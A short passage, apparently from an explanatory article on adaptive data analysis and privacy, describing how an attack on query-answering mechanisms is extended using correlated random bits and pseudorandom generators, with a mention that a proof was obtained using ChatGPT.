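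Masks alone don't extend this attack to mechanisms that read the whole query, because these could use the random-looking entries as a source of randomness. Cohen and colleagues solved this with a proof they obtained using ChatGPT. Their construction fills the irrelevant entries with random bits, correlated between neighbouring queries so that the mechanism's answers usually change only when its own data change. It requires records of about n²·ln n bits.

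If pseudorandom generators exist, a deterministic mechanism can still answer about n² queries from an analyst with limited computing power. It extracts a few random bits from its sample and uses a generator to stretch them into all the noise it needs.
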